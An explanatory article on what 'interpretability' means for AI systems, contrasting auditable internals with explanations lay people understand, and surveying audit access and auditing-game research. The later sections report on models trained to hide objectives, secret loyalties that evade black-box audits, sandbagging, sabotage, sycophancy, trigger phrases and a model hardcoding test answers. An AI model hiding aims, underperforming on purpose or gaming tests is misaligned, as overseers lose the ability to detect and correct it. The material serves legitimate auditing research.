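# Two definitions of AI interpretability: internals that can be audited and explanations that non-experts understand

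## What people mean when they call an AI system interpretable

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators all ask for it, but they mean different things by it. Some want a qualified examiner to be able to check what happens inside the system. Others want the people affected by a result, such as patients or prospective tenants, to be able to understand it without technical training. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the other, so a buyer or regulator learns very little from a claim that a system is interpretable if the claim doesn't specify which meaning is intended.

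### Models, parameters and black boxes

Most of the systems at issue are trained models. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain that programmers completely determine the predictions of traditional rule-based software, whereas in machine learning they specify only how the system learns to predict from data. This training produces a mathematical function by setting its parameters, which are numbers. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as a fixed function that gives a prediction for an input once its parameters are in place.

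Models differ enormously in how much people can learn by looking at their parameters. In a linear model, the prediction is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The sign of each weight shows whether its input pushes the prediction up or down, and the size shows how strongly. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) caution in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when inputs rise and fall together, a weight no longer isolates its own input's contribution. A deep neural network is much harder to read. It passes its input through many layers of simple connected units, and Beisbart and Räz note that even scientists who know every parameter cannot easily match the activity of those units to anything people recognise in the data.

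People call such a network a black box. They also use the phrase for a system whose owner keeps it closed. Gambhir and colleagues, for example, apply it to proprietary language models, which users cannot examine because they have no access. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies, because publishing a model's parameters ends the secrecy but does not reduce the complexity.

### A rental decision, seen from two sides

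Suppose a landlord screens applicants with a small trained model. The numbers here are invented, but the case resembles one that Broniatowski (2021) describes in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model has two inputs: h, the applicant's years of rental history, and r, the applicant's income divided by the rent. It computes a score:

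z = −3 + 0.6h + 1.0r

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1 that the tenancy will succeed. The model accepts anyone with a probability of 0.5 or above, which means a score of zero or above.

One applicant earns 2,500 a month, wants a flat that costs 1,000 and has never rented before.

| Application | h | r | z | Probability | Result |
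|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Rejected |
| With one year of rental history | 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Accepted |
| With more income relative to rent | 0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Accepted |

An auditor, meaning anyone authorised to examine the system in order to answer set questions about it, can learn a good deal from that one line of algebra. The model doesn't use the applicant's postcode, because it has no such input, and a higher income can never count against someone, because the weight on r is positive. The auditor can also recompute the 0.38 by hand to confirm that the software followed the equation. But the equation alone doesn't show whether the model turns away young people more often, who may tend to have short rental histories. To find that out, the auditor would need records of who applied.

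The applicant gets a letter whose only explanation is "you were turned down because you have no rental history." This is true, since the model would have accepted the applicant with one year of history and nothing else changed. The letter implies a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to change. The explanation is also useful. Broniatowski observes of a similar case that the applicant can understand it without any experience of machine learning, and that the remedy is to establish a rental history.

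But the sentence leaves out income. A flat at 800 a month would have raised r to about 3.1, which would have worked as well as a year of renting and got the same applicant accepted that day. The omission is serious for this applicant, because it is hard to build up a rental history while landlords keep refusing people who lack one. The letter also omits that ten months of history would have been enough. A reader who can work through the equation can find all of this in it.

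### Explanations produced after the fact

The sentence in the letter is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the usual sources, which include separate, simpler models that imitate most of a black box's behaviour and estimates of how much each variable matters. Large language models can also write justifications of their own outputs. The glossary puts the word "explanation" in quotation marks because many of these products may not be genuine scientific explanations.

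Feature attributions estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP and LIME are the common methods. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how both methods score the words in a text by altering particular words and measuring how the prediction changes. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. SHAP divides the difference between a baseline prediction and the actual prediction among the inputs.

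If the two inputs to the rental model vary independently, each one's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the average applicant's value. Suppose the average applicant has four years of rental history and an income three times the rent. Rental history then contributes 0.6 × (0 − 4) = −2.4 and income contributes 1.0 × (2.5 − 3) = −0.5, so the lack of history is the main reason for the rejection. Now suppose the building attracts well-paid first-time renters, who average half a year of history and an income 3.5 times the rent. History then contributes −0.3 and income −1.0, so income is the main reason. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but the comparison group is different. A letter that gave income as the main reason would therefore have been as true as the one that gave rental history.

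### How the words changed places

Interest in explainable AI goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules elicited from specialists, but researchers never settled on a vocabulary. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Lipton sorted these into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training procedure. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, for instance from a verbal justification or from similar past cases, and it may be useful without revealing any mechanism. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this second way, because they can give reasons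 for their decisions but nobody can read those decisions directly from their brains.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The definition doesn't specify which human, so an engineer and a tenant both qualify, even though terms that suit one may baffle the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the user's experience among the factors likely to affect what kind of explanation someone needs, but their definition fits a debugging tool and a plain-language letter equally well.

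Broniatowski used psychological research on how people draw meaning from numbers and text to distinguish explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer detected an irregularity in the fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. NIST adopted this usage in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, where explainability answers "how" a system made a decision and interpretability answers "why" and what the decision means to the user.

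Common machine-learning usage is nearly the opposite of the NIST framework's. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper aimed at industry, uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Gambhir and colleagues also use "interpretability" for a model's inner workings, and say their definitions are in line with common usage in the AI community. An engineer used to these definitions would read a requirement in the NIST framework about users' comprehension as one about the model's internals.

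The reversal is only partial, however, because Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" to mean connecting what one has found inside a model to existing scientific knowledge, which is a task for specialists and has little to do with a tenant's needs. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get a more understandable one. On their account, even an enormous neural network is already explainable, because a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction "rather stipulative". They object that computer scientists who want interpretability want to understand the model, and do not usually have an explanation in hand that needs simplifying. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and define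 both in terms of understanding.

The international standards bodies have chosen "explainability" as an umbrella term. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This improves on "a human" because anyone who claims a system is explainable has to specify an audience. But Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors distinguishing explainability from interpretability and others using the words interchangeably.

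### Why Lipton's division is a different one

Lipton's two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation, do not correspond neatly to the two audiences, because transparency can also serve non-experts and auditors can also use post-hoc explanations.

Engineers routinely use post-hoc methods. Broniatowski describes an image classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf. LIME identified the snow in the background as the reason for the label, and a data scientist could use that information to repair the classifier. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify how a network's individual components work together to produce its predictions, fits Lipton's division even less well. Researchers apply it to trained models, so it is post-hoc in its timing, but its aim is to explain the internal mechanism. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) presents it as the stricter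 conception of interpretability, which AI safety requires, and leaves the looser one, a human's understanding of the cause of a decision, to policy and compliance. Lipton anticipated the overlap and wrote that the division "is not absolute", because some post-hoc analyses try to determine what a model's parameters mean.

A transparent model can also serve a lay person directly if it is small enough. Multiplying the rental equation by ten turns it into a points card, which gives six points for each year of rental history plus ten times the ratio of income to rent. The applicant needs 30 points to be accepted and has 25. The card omits the probability but gives the same decision as the equation in every case. Anyone who can add up can use it to compare flats, and an auditor could use it too.

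This depends on the model being tiny. A card with 200 lines would not help any tenant, and Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short equation requires some knowledge to read. Broniatowski notes that people who describe simple models as inherently interpretable tend to assume a user with enough data-science training to understand them, and most prospective tenants have never seen a logistic function.

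### Auditability and lay understanding

"Interpretability" and "explainability" can each have either meaning, depending on the author, so the plainer terms "auditability" and "lay understanding" are safer. Auditability means that an authorised examiner can inspect a system's internal structure and get checkable answers to specific questions. Lay understanding means that a person without technical training can understand what an output means and why the system gave it, well enough to act on it. The recipient of an explanation is the person it is meant for, who may be a user of the system or someone its decisions affect.

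Neither term refers to a technique, since a feature attribution or an equation may help an auditor, a recipient, both or neither. In the rental case, the equation makes the model auditable as it stands. The letter gives the applicant some lay understanding, enough to start building a rental history but not enough to consider a cheaper flat.

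## Interpretability as auditability

The rental equation is easy to audit because it fits on one line. With a larger system, an auditor may have a model they can't read, or complete records about a model they don't have. A definition of auditability has to specify which of these is enough.

### From good records to readable internals

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain "accurate and relevant auditable artefacts" for answering concrete questions about an AI system. Artefacts are evidence, such as design documents or logs from the running system. The questions range from simple ones, such as who created the model, to more involved ones, such as which measures the developers took against bias.

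Waltersdorfer and colleagues apply the definition to two industrial projects. In one, software extracts key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency, and its operators want to know its average confidence for each type of fact. In the other, a platform pools health data from small companies, and its auditors want to know whether it checked users' consent when it collected the data. The operators and auditors can answer these questions from logs, without examining a model's internals.

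*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation against set standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". The paper still counts the opacity of complex models among the main obstacles to auditing. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes auditability from interpretability and explainability, and defines it by the questions auditors ask, such as whether a model has bugs, unintended biases or security risks.

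These definitions suit the auditing profession, but they are too broad to define "interpretable". A company with excellent records could largely meet all three while running a model that nobody understands. A narrower definition concerns the model's internal structure. A system is auditable in this sense, for a given auditor and question, if the auditor can inspect the parts that bear on the question, work out an answer from them, and set out the reasoning so that a second auditor can check it.

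Whether a model can be audited therefore depends on the question. An auditor can tell from the rental equation whether postcode matters, for example, but not whether the landlord turns away more young people.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Inspecting a model is of little use if the auditor can't understand it. Lipton defines transparency separately for the whole model, its parts and its training.

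Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output themselves. In Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition narrow the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. The rental model easily meets this standard. A network with 70 billion parameters fails it under any reasonable time limit, since looking at one parameter per second would take about 2,200 years.

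Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this test even if its equation is short. Lipton also warns against taking an intuitive reading at face value, and gives the example of a model that predicts flu from vaccination, where the sign of the weight may depend on whether the model also includes age. Some invented numbers show how:

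| Group | Vaccinated people who catch flu | Unvaccinated people who catch flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups, but a model that leaves out age would give vaccination a positive weight, because older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. That weight accurately describes how the model makes predictions, but an auditor who reads it could easily conclude, wrongly, that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

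Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that tiny changes to the training data, including the order of the examples, can affect the resulting model. An auditor's findings about a system may therefore not hold after a developer retrains it.

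### Rudin's case for models that are simple by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of following the usual practice of building a black box and explaining it with a second method. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and the people relying on it may not know which. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

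Developers often accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. In the published version of the article, Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that the smooth trade-off often drawn between them is not typical when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. It would also be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

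Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. In *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from IAPA, an Australian association of analytics professionals, Rudin says that if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, that is true of any survey with at least 69 entries, because 0.99^69 is just under 0.5. With three entries, only about 3% of surveys would contain a mistake.

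Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, writing in *AI & Society* in 2026, call simple models "laudable where they can be developed", but say that they are difficult to build for text and images, so Rudin's advice suits tenant screening much better than a chatbot. A readable model can also be a bad one. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says of interpretability that "it yields clarity, not a guarantee". The rental equation, for example, would be just as readable if it subtracted points for being under 25.

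### Four hard cases

The definition is easiest to test on systems that have some of what an auditor needs and lack the rest.

| System | A question the auditor can answer | A question the auditor cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large network with published weights that nobody can read | Is the company running the model it published? | Does the model guess applicants' ethnicity from their names? |
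| Decision tree with 10,000 nodes | Why did the tree reject this applicant? | What is the tree's overall policy, in a form one person can keep in mind? |
| Secret rule with three factors | How does the rule score the applications I submit? | Which three factors does it use? |
| Opaque model with complete logs and documents | Which version made this decision, and from what data? | Why did those data lead to a rejection? |

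**The published network** gives the auditor full access but little that a person can understand. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as systems that their developers have at least partly opened. The auditor can count the layers and compare files. But Beisbart and Räz describe the philosopher Paul Humphreys's sense of opacity, in which a process has too many relevant steps for anyone to follow in a reasonable time. Deep networks are opaque in this sense both when they learn and when they produce an output.

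The decision tree is more auditable than it looks. A tree of this size has roughly 5,000 yes-or-no tests and 5,000 end points. If it is evenly balanced, the path to any single decision has at most 13 tests, since 2^13 is 8,192. Lipton noted that a tree's total size may grow much faster than its paths do, and suggested dividing simulatability into two types, one based on total size and the other on path length. No one could take in 5,000 paths at once, but a short program can check whether a higher income can ever turn an acceptance into a rejection. It compares every accepting end point with every rejecting one, at most 6.25 million pairs, and a second auditor can write another program to check the result. So a model can be auditable on a question about its overall behaviour even if no one can simulate the whole model. Large networks have far too many possible inputs for an exhaustive check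 of this kind.

**The secret rule** would take minutes to audit, but only the owner's staff or a regulator with the power to demand it could do so. The dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows how hard it is to judge such a rule from outside. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias after building a model that used race to reproduce its results. But COMPAS might be relying only on age and criminal history, which, as IAPA's article points out, are correlated with race. Anyone with the formula could see which inputs it uses but, as with the rental equation, would still need data on the people it scores to judge whether it treats groups unequally.

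**The documented black box** meets the broad definition of auditability for many questions, but fails the narrow one for any question about the model's reasoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar situation, typical of a business that runs another company's model, in which investigators have the prompts, the logs and a record of the system's actions, but not the weights. They can reconstruct what happened in an incident much better than they can explain why it happened. Documents can also show some things that weights can't, such as whether the developers tested for bias before release and who approved the result.

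### Krishnan's objection: why look inside at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. The argument of Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination.
2. They can say what those ends are without mentioning interpretability.
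3. They can often reach those ends without anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm.
4. Treating interpretability as the goal therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem, and draws attention away from the others.

Krishnan also argues that inspecting a system's internals would not always help. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes its comparison with a person who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. Even a perfectly accurate description might give no reason to accept the answer.

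This becomes an objection to internal audits if we also assume that bias and error show up in behaviour, where testing can find them. An auditor could send the landlord's system pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists several advantages of such tests: they work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats black-box access, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit.

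*EIS II*, an essay written for engineers, illustrates the objection with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in neural networks, traces the error to particular neurons, but her theory is slightly wrong and her repair causes new mistakes. Bob, who knows nothing about networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people, suggests better data, and mostly fixes the problem. Bob's success is invented, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that Google instead stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, at least as of 2018.

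A real case only partly supports the objection. Researchers led by Obermeyer found that a proprietary healthcare algorithm applied to millions of Americans was biased against Black people. They did this without seeing inside the algorithm, but they needed large, detailed datasets. *Machine learning in medicine* argues that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work considerably easier.

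Beisbart and Räz reply to Krishnan that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that it may also be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. The second point is more relevant to auditing. An auditor who can read a model may find a problem that nobody had thought of, whereas testing for one, such as discrimination by name, requires thinking of it first. Krishnan's conclusion is also fairly modest, since Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper makes no "decisive case" for abandoning the concept.

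### Rare inputs and hidden aims

Testing is least reliable at revealing rare errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system might fail. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million and an auditor tries 10,000 random inputs. The chance that every test passes is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. If the model then handles ten million requests, it will fail about ten times. Someone who wants to hide a failure can make it much rarer. A trigger phrase of five words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10^20 forms, so random testing has practically no chance of finding it.

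A hidden aim is harder to find because the system may behave normally whenever someone is testing it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained a secret loyalty into models, and black-box audits missed it when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets out conditions under which no behavioural test can reveal that a system is deliberately underperforming. For example, if a capable system imitates a weaker one perfectly, their outputs are the same, so a behavioural test can't tell them apart. One remedy the paper gives is a source of information that the system doesn't control. A network's internal activity might be such a source, provided the system can't manipulate that too.

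### The argument for access beyond the black box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets auditors examine everything inside the model and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material outside the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

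Casper and colleagues' main point is that an auditor can show that a failure exists by producing it in a black-box test, but can't show that no failure exists from a finite number of tests without further assumptions. They illustrate this with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor could try many conversations and find no political pandering. Stronger evidence of its absence would be that no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, since a model that doesn't register a user's politics can't adapt to them. In practice, an auditor can only report that particular classifiers failed, and a better one might succeed.

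Other parts of the case have little to do with understanding the model. White-box auditors can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back. Neither technique requires knowing what any individual neuron represents. The unreadable published network is therefore easier to test than a closed one.

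This narrows the disagreement with Krishnan, who could welcome gradient searches as another way to reach the ends that matter without interpreting anything. Casper and colleagues have shown that auditors often need access to a model's internals. Their argument that auditors also need to understand those internals rests mainly on examples like sycophancy, where the aim is to rule out a failure. They acknowledge that the methods for doing this are imperfect and that analyzing large models thoroughly remains an open challenge.

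Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare the second arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.

### Auditors' access in 2025 and 2026

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of the most capable models still had only black-box access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, but say that the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

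*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate from access to the model. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper defines three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and links them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also considers the risks of giving access, since even the probabilities behind a model's outputs can help an evaluator work out the model's size and design.

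In September 2026 the debate turned to access to the companies themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their firms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions. The research organisation GovAI supported the idea in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends giving evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Even white-box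 tests of a finished model could miss these risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the assessment's scope. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. The next day, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

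Embedded evaluators would mostly gain outside-the-box access, which would let them examine a company's decisions and safeguards far more closely than an outsider could. But an evaluator with all of an employee's permissions would still find the models as hard to read as the published network, because the developers' own staff can't read most of what the weights contain.

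## How reliably auditors can read a model's internals

Access to a network's weights helps an auditor only if the auditor can draw correct conclusions from them. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they hide something in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can tell a correct finding from a plausible mistake, which is rarely possible with an ordinary commercial model.

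### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, so they give high scores to some answers that people would not want. A red team trained a language model to exploit those biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

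*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. An auditor can search training data without understanding the network. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors with generous access can uncover a hidden objective, but much weaker evidence that they can do so by reading the weights.

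People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, AI agents replayed the same game many times. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

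Across these repeated attempts, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool that searches training documents by meaning were key. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks. However, Anthropic warns that the agents' results may be unrepresentative because it had also used this game while developing them.

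A later game tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform, a behaviour known as sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough. The auditors did not try sparse autoencoders, one of the main interpretability tools, because training one for every model would have taken too long. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can hope to recognise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the researchers later tried the tool on two of the models and disagreed about how useful it would have been. Some features seemed to relate to knowingly making mistakes, but the strength of one of them only weakly matched how much a model was underperforming.

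### Auditing tools compared on 56 models

Testing one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one tougher than the other, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

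An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool had an auxiliary model write many varied openings of plain text, which the target model continued outside its usual chat format. Two similar black-box tools also passed 50%.

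The white-box tools did less well, and their value depended on the target's training. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. One technique, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

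Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped a great deal in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. When the agent audited one of these models, it found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using the autoencoder, which had picked out features related to AI governance. With either of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent notice this.

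The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder picked out features about programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

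Behavioural evidence is also easy to overlook. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among so many transcripts. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly in under two hours.

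AuditBench may also overstate how well white-box tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, so an aim that developed more gradually could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would help as much with naturally occurring ones.

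### How researchers find a circuit

For most questions about a real model, nobody knows the correct answer, so the next best check is whether a second auditor, working independently, reaches the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this check to circuit discovery, one of the most developed methods in mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour.

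Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An analyst looking for a circuit in it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a narrow behaviour and write prompts that produce it. Mahale's was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, Ann.
2. Draw the network as a graph. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks of neurons, which process it further. The graph has 32,491 connections.
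3. Write a corrupted version of each prompt, for example with the names changed so that "Ann" is no longer the right answer.
4. Estimate how much each connection matters. The analyst replaces the signal that passes along it with something uninformative, such as zero, an average or the signal from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Common methods estimate all these effects at once from gradients, because testing thousands of connections separately is slow.
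5. Keep the connections that matter most, up to some threshold. These are the circuit.
6. Check the circuit, either by running it with everything else disabled or by removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Competent analysts can make different choices at most of these steps, such as using an average instead of a zero or setting a stricter threshold. Miller and colleagues, whose software Mahale used, had already found that scores for a circuit's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model works, are very sensitive to such details.

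### Would two auditors agree?

Mahale varied seven of these choices and took every option from published software. The preregistered plan had 18,480 combinations, but one method of scoring connections crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim about it.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might put in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The main version describes which of the network's layers the behaviour mostly depends on (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements.

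To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated a flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the total number of analyses, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. Suppose ten auditors analyse a model, and six attribute a behaviour to its early layers, three to its late layers and one to its middle layers. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the 45 pairs of auditors, 15 agree on the early layers and three on the late layers, so 27 disagree, and 27/45 = 0.6.

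In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. The two conclusions contradict each other, and an auditor who ran only one analysis could not know how common the other was.

Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if at least a set share of all defensible analyses supports it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%. At that level, ten auditors who split eight to two would just meet the standard, even though 16 of their 45 pairs, or 36%, would disagree.

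Standardising any single choice in the method would still leave frequent disagreement. Fixing the metric used to judge the circuit helped most, but reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. A regulator could also easily standardise the wrong choice. How an analyst disabled connections and which corrupted prompts they used together explained most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one hardly changed how often the statements disagreed.

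### Statements for overseers and for affected people

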